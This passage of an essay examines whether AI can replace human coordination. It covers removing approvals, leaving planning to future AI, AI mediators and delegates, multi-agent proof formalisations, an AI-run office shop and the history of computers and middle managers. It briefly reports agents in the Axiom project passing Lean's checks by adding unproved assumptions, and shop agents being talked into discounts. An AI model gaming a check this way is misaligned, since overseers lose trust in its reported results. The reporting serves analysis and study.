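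Amdahl's law shows why this is attractive. In the software example, AI cut the total from 100 days to 73. Suppose 20 of the remaining days are spent waiting for managers to approve routine matters. Without those approvals, the total falls to 53 days, which makes the whole process 1.9 times as fast as it was originally, up from 1.37 times with AI alone. Removing the wait saves 20 days, compared with the 27 saved by automating the programming.

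The hard part is deciding in advance which decisions are routine. A shop might let AI approve any refund under £100 because each mistake would cost little. A fraudster who learned the rule could claim £99 a thousand times. A clerk might notice something odd by the tenth claim, although an AI system that compared claims might notice sooner. The firm therefore needs someone to watch how its automatic decisions add up and change the rules when they go wrong. That takes far fewer people than approving each refund, but they need to understand the business well.

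Approvals also give people a chance to object. A manager who has to approve a plan can ask why the firm is doing it at all, even if the paperwork is in order. If AI approves it instead, the plan moves faster, but the manager may not hear about it until after customers have.

Cheek argues that firms with fewer human decisions do better in competition, but showing this would take evidence from many firms. If he is right, firms may remove people too early, because the time saved shows up within weeks, while a fault that a reviewer would have caught may take years to appear. A cautious firm could lose customers to a faster rival long before anyone knew which was right.

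## Whether long-term planning can be left to future AI

If people won't have time to check everything AI produces, they could save some time by putting off decisions until AI can make them well. Some people who expect superintelligence soon would leave almost all long-term planning to it.

### The case for waiting

The argument for waiting is that people should work on alignment now and leave other planning for later, whether or not superintelligence turns out to be aligned. If it is misaligned, it will take control, and nobody's plans for pensions or space law will matter. If it is aligned, it will plan better than anyone alive today. The philosopher Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse set out this argument in order to answer it in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI.

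They agree with part of this argument. If AI will soon be much better at finding new drugs, chemists who search by hand today make a difference only until that AI arrives. Suppose a team needs ten years to find a promising drug and a future AI would need one. If the AI arrives in three years, it finds the drug in year four, and the team gains nothing by starting now. If the AI takes twelve years to arrive, the team finds the drug three years before the AI would.

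People can therefore leave the search for a drug to future AI, as long as they expect that AI fairly soon. Waiting might delay the drug by a few years, but the AI's drug would work just as well as the team's. But testing a drug requires patients and hospitals as well as ideas, so a health service could sensibly put off the search and still start building up its capacity to run trials.

### A century of change in ten years

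MacAskill and Moorhouse think that many other decisions can't wait, largely because they expect technology to change quickly. In March 2025 they estimated that the computing power available to run AI was growing about 2.5-fold a year, while the computing power needed to run AI of a given ability was falling about tenfold a year. Together, these trends allow 25 times as much AI work each year, whereas human research effort grows by about 4 per cent a year.

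Suppose AI and human researchers each do one unit of research in the year that AI catches up. A year later AI does 25 units and people do 1.04, so the total rises from 2 to about 26. Discoveries would not multiply that fast, since many depend on slow experiments, and limits on electricity and chips would eventually slow the growth in computing. But MacAskill and Moorhouse think AI will probably drive a century of technological progress in less than a decade. They expect mathematics to speed up more than particle physics or drug development, and mathematics has since begun to speed up.

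To illustrate this, they imagine the years from 1925 to 2025 compressed into ten years. The first people walk on the Moon in 1929. The Manhattan Project starts in October 1926, and the bomb falls on Hiroshima three months later. The Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours, and Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum.

If AI made technology advance ten times faster, people wouldn't think and act ten times faster to match. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest imagining that technology changes at its normal pace while everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. Many institutions wouldn't speed up either, because politicians serve fixed terms, treaties take years to negotiate, and governments often learn what works by trying something and waiting for the results. A president elected for four years would face what is, at today's pace, forty years' worth of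 new technology before the next election.

Legislatures can move faster in an emergency, and AI advisers could help them understand what they were voting on. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect such advisers to help significantly, but they think human brains and institutional timetables would still slow decisions down unless people stopped making the decisions themselves.

### Decisions that can't wait

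Some problems may arrive before AI can help with them. For example, AI that spreads persuasive falsehoods could appear before AI that helps governments deal with it, and a small group might use AI to seize power before anyone builds a superintelligence.

In other cases the problem comes late but the chance to solve it comes early. The clearest example is an agreement between the United States and China to share power after one of them builds superintelligence. Suppose each has an even chance of getting there first, and the winner would otherwise control everything. They could agree that the winner will keep 80 per cent of the world's resources and the loser will get 20. A country probably values the first fifth of those resources far more than the last fifth. A simple way to represent this is to value each share by its square root. Without the agreement, each country can expect

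½ × √1 + ½ × √0 = 0.5

With it, each can expect

½ × √0.8 + ½ × √0.2 ≈ 0.67

Both countries should sign. But once a country has won, it gets √1 = 1 if it doesn't share and √0.8 ≈ 0.89 if it does, so it has no selfish reason to sign. On these numbers, that reason would disappear as soon as a country put its chance of winning above about 81 per cent, which could happen well before the race ended. An aligned superintelligence wouldn't necessarily help, because it would serve the winner, who no longer wants to share.

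Signing early doesn't guarantee that the winner will keep its word, and MacAskill and Moorhouse admit that making such promises credible is very hard. They suggest that AI could help. For instance, if each country could verify what rules the other's AI followed, it could better predict how that AI would behave after the race.

Some work has to start early because it takes a long time. MacAskill and Moorhouse expected countries to reach major new agreements on outer space by about 2027, and the last significant one had stayed effectively unchanged for nearly 60 years. Even postponing a decision can take planning. Countries might agree that nobody will send spacecraft to settle other star systems until superintelligence has helped work out fair rules. That would leave most of the thinking to AI, but people would have to negotiate the pause first.

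People would also have to make sure that governments used the AI well. In 2025, British and American officials working on sensitive matters could not easily use the best models. Leaders often choose advisers for loyalty, and might prefer an AI that flattered them to one that told them they were wrong. Developers can decide now how an AI adviser should behave, and governments can decide who should have access.

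Planning early is difficult mainly because people don't know what to plan for. Nobody in 1925 could have drafted a sensible treaty on nuclear weapons. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept this, and see limited value in preparing now for nanotechnology, which they expect to come late. Their argument is therefore stronger for general preparations, such as training officials to use AI, than for detailed plans. It also depends less on their forecast than it might seem. If AI improves more slowly than they expect, institutions will have longer to adapt, but people will also go longer without a superintelligence to plan for them.

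### Tools that help people reach agreements

People could also use the AI they already have to coordinate better. If agreements became easier to reach, people might make many more of them. A forum post, *Coordination explosion before intelligence explosion...?*, suggests that this could happen before AI can rapidly improve itself. One reader replied that people have tried very hard to solve coordination problems for a long time, so these may be the last problems AI solves.

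Forethought has sketched several tools of this kind. One would let two parties check that both were keeping an agreement without showing each other their secrets. They would agree on an AI auditor and the questions it should answer. The auditor would read one side's confidential records, report the answers to both and then delete its copy. Two countries could use such an auditor to check that neither was exceeding an agreed limit on AI training. But a government could give the auditor forged records, so the auditor might have to send robots with cameras to inspect buildings. Forethought considers the auditor one of the hardest tools to build.

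An AI delegate would interview its user, bargain with other people's delegates through a neutral AI mediator, and return with a proposal and an explanation of its compromises. "Charter tech" would look for weaknesses in an organisation's rules before anyone exploited them. Suppose a committee of twelve needs only five members present to vote, and its chair chooses the meeting dates. A chair who called a meeting on a public holiday might pass almost anything with three votes. AI could spot that flaw when the committee adopted its rules.

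Other tools would help people see what is coming. Forethought's *Design sketches* (2026) describes a forecasting system that anyone could question as easily as a search engine, and a simulator that would play out hundreds of versions of a proposed policy. It also describes a service that would examine public records to suggest why a politician or company had done something. Forecasters can learn from their mistakes when events prove them wrong, but nobody can check a scenario for 2040 until then. Past events are also least useful for predicting something that has never happened, such as the arrival of superintelligence.

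The British government's research agency ARIA has begun to support work on similar ideas. In its programme thesis, Obadia (2026) argues that AI is collapsing transaction costs.

### Bargaining over everyday conflicts

In *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, Krier imagines what people could do if transaction costs almost disappeared. Krier works on AI policy at Google DeepMind but wrote the essay in a personal capacity. He starts from Ronald Coase's argument that a polluter and a neighbour could settle their dispute privately if the costs of bargaining were low enough. They rarely are, so governments impose general rules, which treat a slight nuisance and a serious harm alike.

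In Krier's example, a delivery driver wants to use a street where a child has asthma. Each household's agent names a price for putting up with the fumes, and the truck's agent either pays or sends the truck another way. If the detour would cost £3 and the households ask for £2.56 in total (4p each from 39 households and £1 from the child's family), the truck's agent pays and the truck drives through. If one of the 39 also asks for £1, the total rises to £3.52 and the truck takes the detour. When a neighbour in labour needs to reach hospital, every agent drops its price to zero. The agents make arrangements too detailed for any council to write into a rule, and they spare the driver from negotiating with forty households in person, which would be impossible.

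Someone still has to decide who starts with the right to the street. If truck drivers held that right, the residents would have to pay them £3 to stay away, and a poor family that would accept the fumes for £1 might not have £1 to spend on avoiding them. Krier accepts this and would let existing law and democratic politics decide who holds such rights. He would also have people vote as equals on matters such as a neighbourhood's character, and would use public money to give poorer people an agent.

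Bargaining can also fail because somebody holds out for more money. Krier suggests that homeowners negotiating with a developer should each privately tell a computer the least they would accept, and then all receive the same price. He argues that honesty is then their best strategy, but an owner can sometimes gain by exaggerating. Suppose three owners would accept £10,000, £20,000 and £30,000, and the developer can spend £150,000. If all three must agree, the common price is £30,000 and the developer pays £90,000. If the third owner claims to need £45,000, the developer still agrees and pays £135,000, so every owner gets £15,000 more. If that owner asks for £60,000, the deal collapses. Krier also suggests taxing people on the values they claim, so that inflating a figure costs them money.

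Krier would keep the state to enforce contracts and to forbid things that nobody should be able to buy, such as the right to make a biological weapon. But a government can break its promises, because no higher court can hold it to them. The winner of a race to superintelligence could do the same. Krier hopes that public records and automatic audits would give governments more reason to keep their promises, though they couldn't force a powerful government to do so.

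### An AI mediator for political disagreements

Most of these tools exist only as sketches, but researchers have tested AI mediators on thousands of people. Public consultation needs to be faster. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) describes how American patients, doctors and other members of the public helped redesign the rules for allocating donated kidneys. The new rules won wide praise, but the process took 20 years.

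Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested a system called the Habermas Machine, named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who thought that rational people would reach agreement if they could debate under ideal conditions. Participants in Britain, usually in groups of five, considered questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. Each person privately wrote a short opinion. One AI model then drafted many possible statements for the group, and another predicted how each member would rank them, so that the system could hold a simulated election. Members ranked the leading statements themselves and criticised the winner, and the system wrote new versions for them to rank.

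In one experiment, 75 groups compared the machine's statements with those of a human mediator, who could earn a bonus for writing the statement the group preferred. Participants chose the machine's statement 56 per cent of the time. The mediators were trained amateurs, so the result doesn't show that AI is better than a professional mediator.

Groups also became less divided. After they used the machine, the larger side's lead over the smaller side on a question grew by about eight percentage points on average. In the first main set of groups, the share that were unanimous rose from 22.8 to 38.6 per cent. Groups whose members only read one another's opinions did not converge. But groups converged in much the same way when a human mediator's statement won, so the process may matter more than the AI.

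The machine's statements reflected minority views as well as the majority's. In divided groups, the minority averaged 29 per cent of members, and its views had a weight of 0.29 in the first statements and 0.36 in the revised ones. Tessler and colleagues also ran an online citizens' assembly with 200 people chosen to represent the British population. Support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39 to 51 per cent, but views on Brexit did not change.

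Agreeing on a statement is easier than agreeing on who gives something up. *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI agents drafting policies on behalf of simulated people always agreed at the earliest opportunity in 1,000 discussions. Serious disagreement appeared only after the researchers made the agents divide a fixed budget. The three ministers with one space programme to choose would have the same trouble. A mediator might help by suggesting a new option, such as a telescope now and a Mars probe later, but it couldn't increase the budget.

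Some critics think agreement is the wrong goal. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports Volpe's objection that a system built to produce consensus may conflict with people's freedom to argue for themselves. On Volpe's reading, Habermas did not think debate should aim at consensus. Tessler and colleagues reply that people may endorse a statement because it describes their disagreement fairly. Such a statement is still useful to a group that has to vote afterwards.

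People may also be reluctant to listen to an AI mediator. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) contrasts the Habermas Machine with a less encouraging survey of 1,850 Germans, although the respondents were judging the idea of AI in deliberation and had not seen what it could write. *Rethinking AI-Mediated Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (2026) describes an experiment with 24 Korean groups, each with three senior members and one junior. The junior members felt less isolated when an AI system posted its own arguments against the majority, but when it reworded the junior's views and mixed them with its own, the seniors tended to dismiss those views as the machine's.

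### Sending a delegate to the discussion

Even with the Habermas Machine, people still have to write opinions and read drafts. An AI delegate could take part for them, which would let them contribute to far more decisions. In *Habermolt*, Low, Duys and colleagues (2026) built a public website where each delegate interviews its user, keeps notes and joins discussions while the user is away.

The delegates tended to sound alike. On a scale where 1 means identical, the average similarity between opinions was 0.745 when delegates worked only from their notes and 0.649 when they had interviewed their users about the topic, though only 33 opinions came from such interviews. In one discussion, 36 of 54 delegates began with the same phrase. Users could correct anything a delegate had written in their name, but only 8 of 91 did. The rest may have been satisfied with what their delegates wrote, or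 may never have read it. A delegate's agreement also hardly amounts to a joint commitment in Gilbert's sense if the user doesn't know about it.

Low and colleagues also found that naming a deadline or the person responsible made a statement easier for a policymaker to act on, but fewer delegates accepted it as their own.

Anthis and colleagues asked 746 Americans to try three ways of dividing an AI safety budget. The participants rated speaking for themselves at 7.6 out of 10, sending a delegate at 6.9, and giving their views to a single AI that decided alone at 6.1. They rated the first two as about equally fair. But those who spoke for themselves were talking to four AI agents, not other people. When the researchers asked participants to compare a delegate with a discussion among humans, they split evenly.

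People also changed their own minds slightly more when they spoke in person. Their preferred budgets moved by 15.4 percentage points on average, compared with 13.9 when a delegate spoke for them. They may have moved almost as much without joining the discussion because the interview made them think or because they read the result.

In nearly 6,000 simulated discussions, AI delegates had more influence when their users told them to write at length or to be less cooperative. Delegates that spoke later or ran on one particular AI model also did better. These results count against Krier's comparison of AI agents to phones, where he points out that a billionaire's phone is no better than anyone else's. Limits on length and a random speaking order could remove some of these advantages, but people who could afford a better negotiator would still have an advantage.

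### Tools that also help people collude

Three fuel companies could use the same tools to overcharge everyone else. Cartels often break down because each member can gain by secretly cutting its prices. A confidential AI auditor could read all three companies' invoices, tell them whether anyone had cheated and then delete the evidence. Small groups could use similar tools to organise crimes or plan a coup.

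Forethought takes this danger seriously, but argues that easier coordination would bring very large benefits and would also help the public organise against people who abused it. It expects companies to build these tools anyway, so it would rather that people who worry about misuse start early and influence the designs. It considers some uses fairly safe, such as open mediation and software that anyone can use to check an organisation's rules. It thinks its forecasting tools will probably do more good than harm, especially if many people have them, but says people should revisit that judgement. It also worries that richer users could buy better forecasts and use them to outmanoeuvre everyone else.

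The public might not be able to organise in time, because the fuel companies need only three users, while the motorists would need thousands before their delegates could bargain effectively. Forethought argues that someone will build the tools anyway. That is a reason to build them carefully, but not to build the secretive ones sooner. Regulators could demand the power to inspect confidential auditors. This would make a cartel easier to catch, but it would also let a government read the private agreements of people who had done nothing wrong.

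## How well teams of AI agents coordinate their own work

Leaving long-term planning to future AI makes sense only if AI can keep a long project on course. The best evidence that AI can do this comes from mathematics, where teams of AI agents finished two very large projects in 2026, each within a few weeks.

### Fermat's Last Theorem

In August 2026, dozens of Claude agents took 11 days to write out every step of a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean, so that a computer could check it. Anthropic announced the result the following month. The theorem states that no positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ when *n* is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published a proof in 1995, but it leaves out steps that experts find obvious and relies on a great deal of earlier work, so mathematicians had expected to spend years writing it out in Lean.

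Tianyi Peng, a researcher at Anthropic, gave AI agents the goal of formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean. The company's log of the run, *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*, records that the only mathematics people wrote was the one-line statement of the theorem. But the agents didn't have to find a strategy, because they followed a published account of Wiles's argument.

The agents' early attempts failed. They lost track of which results depended on which and duplicated one another's work, according to Columbia DAPLab's *Prove2Me* (2026). The project recovered when Anthropic moved it to Prove2Me, a platform Peng's group at Columbia University had designed. Prove2Me keeps a graph that links each statement to the smaller statements needed to prove it. Any agent could split a statement into parts or ask which unproved parts were ready to work on. So the agents divided the work themselves,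 but used a system people had built to keep track of it.

Most disagreements in the log were about whether a statement was true, and a calculation could settle them. Other agents usually checked a statement before anyone tried to prove it. On the last day, one agent approved a false lemma because it had reasoned through a case instead of computing it. A second agent did the computation and found a counterexample before anyone built on the lemma. Claude chose most of the log's excerpts, so they may show the team at its best.

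The agents were poor at predicting how long their work would take. On the morning of the fifth day, their plan allowed one to three weeks for the rest of Mazur's theorem, and they finished it that night. They expected another step to take weeks, and it took two hours and sixteen minutes. One agent thought a lemma would take days, until another noticed that it depended on a result the team expected to take months. These mistakes did little damage, because an agent that finished early could take the next statement. Such mistakes would have mattered much more on Apollo, where a rocket, a spacecraft and a crew had to be ready for the same launch.

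Peng occasionally told the agents what to prioritise, for example to "push" Mazur's theorem. To find out whether they needed him or his platform, Anthropic reran the project with 1,000 agents and a newer model. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes how Anthropic made one agent the lead and the other 999 its helpers. The company gave them a shared database, where they claimed tasks and left notes, and let them work out the rest.

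| | First run | Second run |
|---|---|---|
| Agents | Dozens | 1,000 |
| Means of coordination | Prove2Me | A lead agent and an ordinary database |
| Messages from outside | Occasional advice from people | 19 automatic reminders of the time left |
| Time | 11 days | 28.7 hours |
| Text written, in tokens (word fragments) | About 6 billion | About 2 billion |
| Lines in the proof | 13 million | About 1.9 million |

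The second team was about nine times as fast because it wrote a third as much text and produced about three times as much per hour. The extra agents can therefore account for only part of the improvement.

Anthropic also gave the second team 59 intermediate statements to aim for and 47 lemmas that the first team had proved, so much of the planning was done before the second team started. Still, 1,000 agents divided the remaining work among themselves for more than a day without a person directing them, which is a considerable achievement.

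### The classification of finite simple groups

The second project was larger, and people did more of the coordinating. Finite simple groups are the building blocks of symmetry, much as prime numbers are for whole numbers. The proof that mathematicians have found all of them fills about 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles by about 100 people. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) reports that the company's engineers and mathematicians directed dozens of agents, which turned the proof into 43.1 million lines of Lean in 24 days.

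Axiom set the goal and began with a plan of 108 milestones and about 380 tasks. The agents claimed tasks from a shared list, according to *数十agent，24天挑战数学界巨型工程，还揪出40年前漏洞* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology publication 机器之心. Some broke theorems into parts, while others searched for existing results, wrote proofs or reviewed statements. An agent that needed a result nobody had proved yet could pass the job of proving it to another agent. Mathematicians dealt with the main obstacles, and engineers kept the system running. *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, by Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, lists 31 human contributors, most of them engineers.

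Soon after the start, Axiom found that some agents had finished their tasks by adding unproved assumptions. 机器之心 compares this to proving that a bridge can carry heavy lorries by assuming that its piers are strong enough. Lean accepted the proofs because the conclusions followed from the assumptions. Axiom had to delete tens of thousands of lines and reassign the work.

The project almost stopped on 13 October, when dozens of agents were still writing code but the team completed only one milestone task. The remaining problems contained many smaller ones, and the agents couldn't tell how much of the whole they had solved. Axiom divided the work into smaller, clearer tasks and required agents to explain how their partial results would combine into the theorem they needed.

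That was a failure of planning, because the agents were still good at proving things but had lost track of what was left to prove. 机器之心 credits Axiom with changing the strategy, and it isn't clear whether the agents would have done so themselves.

The agents also found mistakes in the original mathematics. Axiom counted 34 notable departures from the published record that it had to resolve. The most serious concerned a 1986 argument, to which the agents found a counterexample. Axiom consulted two specialists, Richard Lyons and Ronald Solomon, and Solomon's 1976 work suggested another route, which the agents completed by proving a new theorem. Axiom's mathematicians later found a shorter route that didn't need the theorem.

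In early November the company released another similarly ambitious formalisation, described in Axiom's *The Stacks Project, formalized in Lean*. It covers a roughly 7,500-page reference work on algebraic geometry.

### Why formal proof suits teams of agents

A formal proof has a fixed aim, and a computer can check every part of it. Suppose a project has 100 parts and agents get each part right nine times in ten. If nobody can tell which parts are wrong, the chance that all 100 are right is 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about one in 38,000. If a checker catches every mistake and the agents can try again, they need an average of about 111 attempts at individual parts to finish the project. A team that makes mistakes can still produce a correct proof, as long as it can keep retrying.

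Proofs also divide well into separate tasks. When mathematicians began solving problems together online in the Polymath projects, Terence Tao advised choosing problems that would split into simpler ones people could work on in parallel. Quanta Magazine reports that he thought organising and checking the contributions might be the hardest part. Lean now does much of the checking, and a graph like Prove2Me's does much of the organising.

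Even so, some of the work has to happen in order. *AI写下近百万行代码，挑战核验规模庞大的数学证明工程* (韩, 2026) describes a seven-month project at Tsinghua University that formalised four theorems from the same classification. Its agents worked on independent tasks at the same time, but changes that could affect the whole project were made one by one. This was 4.2 times as fast as doing everything in sequence. When the system reached a doubtful point, it stopped and referred it to a person. The project shows that AI can work on one project for months, though people were there to make the difficult judgements.

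A proof can also meet its stated aim but leave out much of what people wanted from it. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, who has £1 million and five years to formalise Fermat's Last Theorem, compiled Anthropic's proof and confirmed that it was correct. In a blog post, Xena's *FLT* (2026), he explains that he still has work to do because he also promised to add basic objects of modern number theory to Lean's shared library and to create a document that helps people explore the modern proof. Anthropic's agents followed an older proof, and most of their code is not yet suitable for the library.

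Nobody had asked the agents to do those other things, so this is hardly a failure of coordination. But a human team would probably have talked about who was going to use the result, since working that out is part of most large projects.

### Work with less definite aims

The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a professional. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5 per cent of projects. By November 2026 the best score had reached 41.3 per cent, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026). The previous score was 17.9 per cent, according to 凤凰网's *全球最强模型”又刷新了，但这还是给人用的吗？* (2026), so much of the gain came in a single step.

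At that rate, the remaining failures may soon disappear. But a freelance project comes with a brief, and someone else has already decided it is worth paying for. An agent could do well on every project in the index and still not be able to decide which ten projects a company should commission, or notice that two of them conflict.

The research group Epoch AI ran a test closer to ordinary employment. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), it gave six recent models tasks from its own research and graded the results by hand. No model met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task, although two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 per cent of the standard, 17 points behind Claude Fable 5.2, even though the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmarks.

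The models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the key findings. A weak first draft of a research report can become the final one because there is no check like Lean, which rejects a bad formal proof so that the agent has to try again. Adding an AI reviewer might not help much, because the models also preferred their own output to better work by people.

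Epoch tested individual models on a few kinds of work at one organisation, so its results can't show how a team of agents would have done. But if one agent can't tell which findings matter, a team of similar agents may divide up the work efficiently and still work on the wrong things.

### When more agents help

Experiments that compare team structures mostly used older models, so their numbers are out of date, but the reasons behind the results may hold for longer. The most systematic study is *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025), in which Kim, Gu and colleagues tested 180 combinations of models, tasks and structures. They compared a single agent with groups that worked independently, groups that talked as equals, groups under a central coordinator, and a mixture of these structures. Every arrangement had the same computing budget, so discussion between agents left less computation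 for the task itself.

| Kind of task | Effect of using a team instead of one agent |
|---|---|
| Financial analysis | About 81 per cent better with a central coordinator |
| Searching the web | About 9 per cent better as equals, almost no change with a coordinator |
| Planning in sequence | 39 to 70 per cent worse with every kind of team |

Financial analysis is easy to divide, since one agent can study costs while another studies sales. In the planning task, each step changed what was possible next, so several agents working together had to keep explaining the current position to one another. This left them less of the budget for thinking about it.

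Kim and colleagues also found that teams helped little or did harm once a single agent could succeed more than about 45 per cent of the time. By their measure, independent agents amplified errors 17.2-fold, and agents under a central coordinator 4.4-fold. If the 45 per cent rule still held, better models would benefit from teams less often. But the rule applied to tasks that one agent could attempt alone, and no single agent could have written 13 million lines of Lean in 11 days.

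Teams of agents appear to do better when their budget isn't fixed. In *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025), Anthropic reported that a lead agent with several helpers beat a single agent by 90.2 per cent on its internal research test. Such systems used about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, so some of the improvement probably came from doing more work rather than from coordination.

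Cursor, which makes programming tools, compared a flat group of agents with a hierarchy on longer projects. *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* (2026) describes how equal agents first coordinated through a shared file, which each had to lock before changing. They held the locks for too long, and twenty agents slowed to the pace of two or three. After Cursor removed the locks, the agents, with nobody in charge, avoided difficult tasks and made small, safe changes. Cursor then separated planners, which explored the code and created tasks, from workers, which completed one task at a time, ignoring the rest. Agents organised this way worked on a web browser for about a week and wrote more than a million lines of code, though that number doesn't measure the browser's quality.

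Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) similarly reports that agents work together efficiently when one can treat another as a tool, giving it a clear request and getting back a clear result. But they have trouble when they must deal with one another as long-term colleagues with different goals and no clear hierarchy. This counts against Patel's prediction of near-perfect coordination if the prediction covers every kind of team, but less so if it covers only firms made of copies that share one goal.

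These results suggest that hierarchy does more than carry information, which Dorsey and Botha consider its main purpose. Cursor's equal agents could all read the same file, but they still needed a person or another agent to take on the hard problems and decide what to do next.

### Shops run by AI

Running a business is a better test of open-ended planning, because the manager has to choose what to sell, handle customers who want favours, and deal with the consequences of earlier decisions. In *Project Vend* (2025), Anthropic and the company Andon Labs let an older Claude model run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. People stocked the shelves, but the model chose products, set prices and ordered supplies.

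The model lost money running the shop. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online, it said only that it would keep the request in mind. It sold metal cubes for less than it had paid, and customers talked it into discounts. One of them pointed out that a staff discount made little sense when almost every customer was on the staff. The model agreed and announced a plan to end discounts, but within days it was offering them again.

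A second phase later that year used newer models and added an AI chief executive to impose discipline. The number of discounts fell by about 80 per cent, and the shop mostly stopped losing money. But the chief executive approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them. Anthropic credited the improvement less to the chief executive than to better tools and to procedures that made the shopkeeper check costs and delivery times before quoting a price. Both agents ran on Claude, so they probably shared the same tendency to please people.

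An AI manager using newer models would very likely do better. The shop was also unusual because its customers enjoyed testing its limits and its owner could afford the losses. This case is more useful for showing what can go wrong than for measuring what AI can do now.

### A test that would settle more

A more decisive test would give a team of agents an aim that people care about but can't fully specify, and leave the team in charge for months. For example, a city could ask the team to cut waiting times at a group of clinics within a year without making care worse. The agents would have to find out why patients were waiting, choose between remedies, negotiate with staff and suppliers, and notice if waits got shorter because clinics were turning difficult patients away.

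The city would need similar clinics under human managers for comparison, and ideally a third group where people set the plan and agents carried it out. It should record every time a person stepped in. Otherwise, the agents might get credit for successes that were due to the engineers, as some of Axiom's were. Independent reviewers who didn't know how each clinic was managed could judge the results, including how patients fared a year later.

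Something should also go wrong during the year, such as a budget cut or a new rule that makes the original plan pointless. A team that is only good at following plans would carry on with it. On 13 October, the Axiom project's agents were busy and productive by most measures but made almost no progress. If a team in charge of clinics several times in a year noticed a day like that by itself, worked out the cause and changed its plan, it would be hard to maintain that AI can coordinate only when people have fixed the aim and a computer can check the answer.

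## Whether firms that adopt AI need fewer human coordinators

Thousands of firms have already adopted AI. Researchers can use these firms' employment records to see whether they end up with fewer managers, but can seldom tell why. Decades ago, when companies were buying their first computers, experts first predicted that middle managers would disappear.

### The forecast of 1958

In 1958 the management scholars Harold Leavitt and Thomas Whisler forecast how computers would change companies by the 1980s. *The Impact of Information Technology on Middle Managers* (Pinsonneault and Kraemer, 1993) sets out the reasoning Leavitt and Whisler shared with later forecasters. They thought middle managers mostly carried information between the top of a company and its operations, and that computers would take over this work. Top managers would take back decisions they had delegated. Most of the remaining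 middle managers would move down into routine work and a few would move up to more creative jobs, leaving a company shaped like an hourglass. Dorsey and Botha's case for reorganising Block starts from much the same view of what managers do.

Klahr and Leavitt's *Tasks, Organization Structures, and Computer Programs* quotes a 1958 article in which Allen Newell and the economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon expected computers to reach "the very core of managerial activity", including judgement and intuition. In a 1960 essay, Simon forecast that within 25 years machines would be technically able to do any job in an organisation. He still expected people to have work, because it would pay to leave them the jobs where machines had the smallest advantage.

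Middle managers soon became more numerous. *The Impact of EDP on Management Organization and Managerial Work* (Myers, 1965) reported early results from ten large American life insurers, whose work was almost entirely handling information. At the insurers that could supply figures, the number of managers had risen sharply, although total employment had grown slowly. Computer specialists accounted for only a small part of the increase. Some of the others were "tandem" managers, appointed to work beside colleagues who couldn't adapt to the new systems, and some were probably trainees hired to replace people who would soon retire.

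About a year later Leavitt, writing with Klahr, conceded that middle managers "have not been swept away", but pointed out that it was not yet 1986. Drucker, in *From Middle Management to Knowledge Organization*, recalls that the boom in middle management lasted twenty years, and that few predictions have failed so fast or so completely. Yet according to Pinsonneault and Kraemer, Drucker himself forecast in 1988 that the United States would lose more than 60 per cent of its middle managers within a decade.

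The insurers hired more managers even though their computers took over a great deal of record-keeping. The failure of the 1958 forecast is therefore some evidence about how firms behave, but it is poor evidence about what AI can do now, because a computer of the 1960s couldn't read a letter.

Pinsonneault and Kraemer reviewed three decades of studies on computing and management, and found that some organisations cut managers while others added them. Computer use was associated with fewer levels of management at 19 insurance companies, but with more levels in 254 city, county and state governments. At a shoe manufacturer, clerical staff fell by 17 per cent and managerial staff rose by more than 22 per cent. Across the American economy, industries that invested more in information technology between 1975 and 1985 tended to employ fewer managers, with a delay of up to five years.

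Pinsonneault and Kraemer suggest that whether computers reduced the number of middle managers depended on who controlled the computers. When top managers made most decisions, including those about computing, they used computers to cut middle managers. Middle managers who had that control used computers to add to their own numbers. Some of the studies they reviewed covered only one or a few organisations, and among those that pointed to fewer managers, only one defined middle management. But if their explanation is right, a company like Block, where the chief executive is directing the change, should cut more managers because of AI than one where each department head buys AI tools separately.

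Large American firms did eventually become flatter. Rajan and Wulf (2006), in *The Flattening Firm*, followed about 300 of them from 1986 to 1999. More managers began reporting directly to the chief executive, and fewer levels separated the chief executive from division heads. The timing is close to what Leavitt and Whisler had forecast, but computers were not the only possible cause. Guadalupe and Wulf later linked some of the flattening to freer trade, which exposed firms to more competition.

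### Tools that inform and tools that connect

The older results may also conflict because people use computers both to handle information and to communicate. In a 2014 study that Farach cites, Bloom and colleagues found that information technology tended to move decisions down a hierarchy, while communication technology tended to move them up.

Suppose a bank clerk receives an unusual loan application. If a database shows her how similar loans turned out, she can decide herself, and her manager has time to oversee more clerks. If she instead has a video link to head office, she can easily ask someone there, so she has less reason to learn to judge such loans, and the bank relies more on the people above her.

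AI can answer a clerk's question, or it can summarise every clerk's applications so that head office can decide them all. *Collaborative Work Management Technologies and Managerial Intensity in U.S. Corporations* proposes a similar distinction, between tools that help managers supervise and tools that reduce how much supervision their subordinates need. A firm that buys AI to monitor its staff may therefore keep a strong hierarchy, while another firm uses the same model to let its staff work alone.

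### Flatter firms after AI adoption

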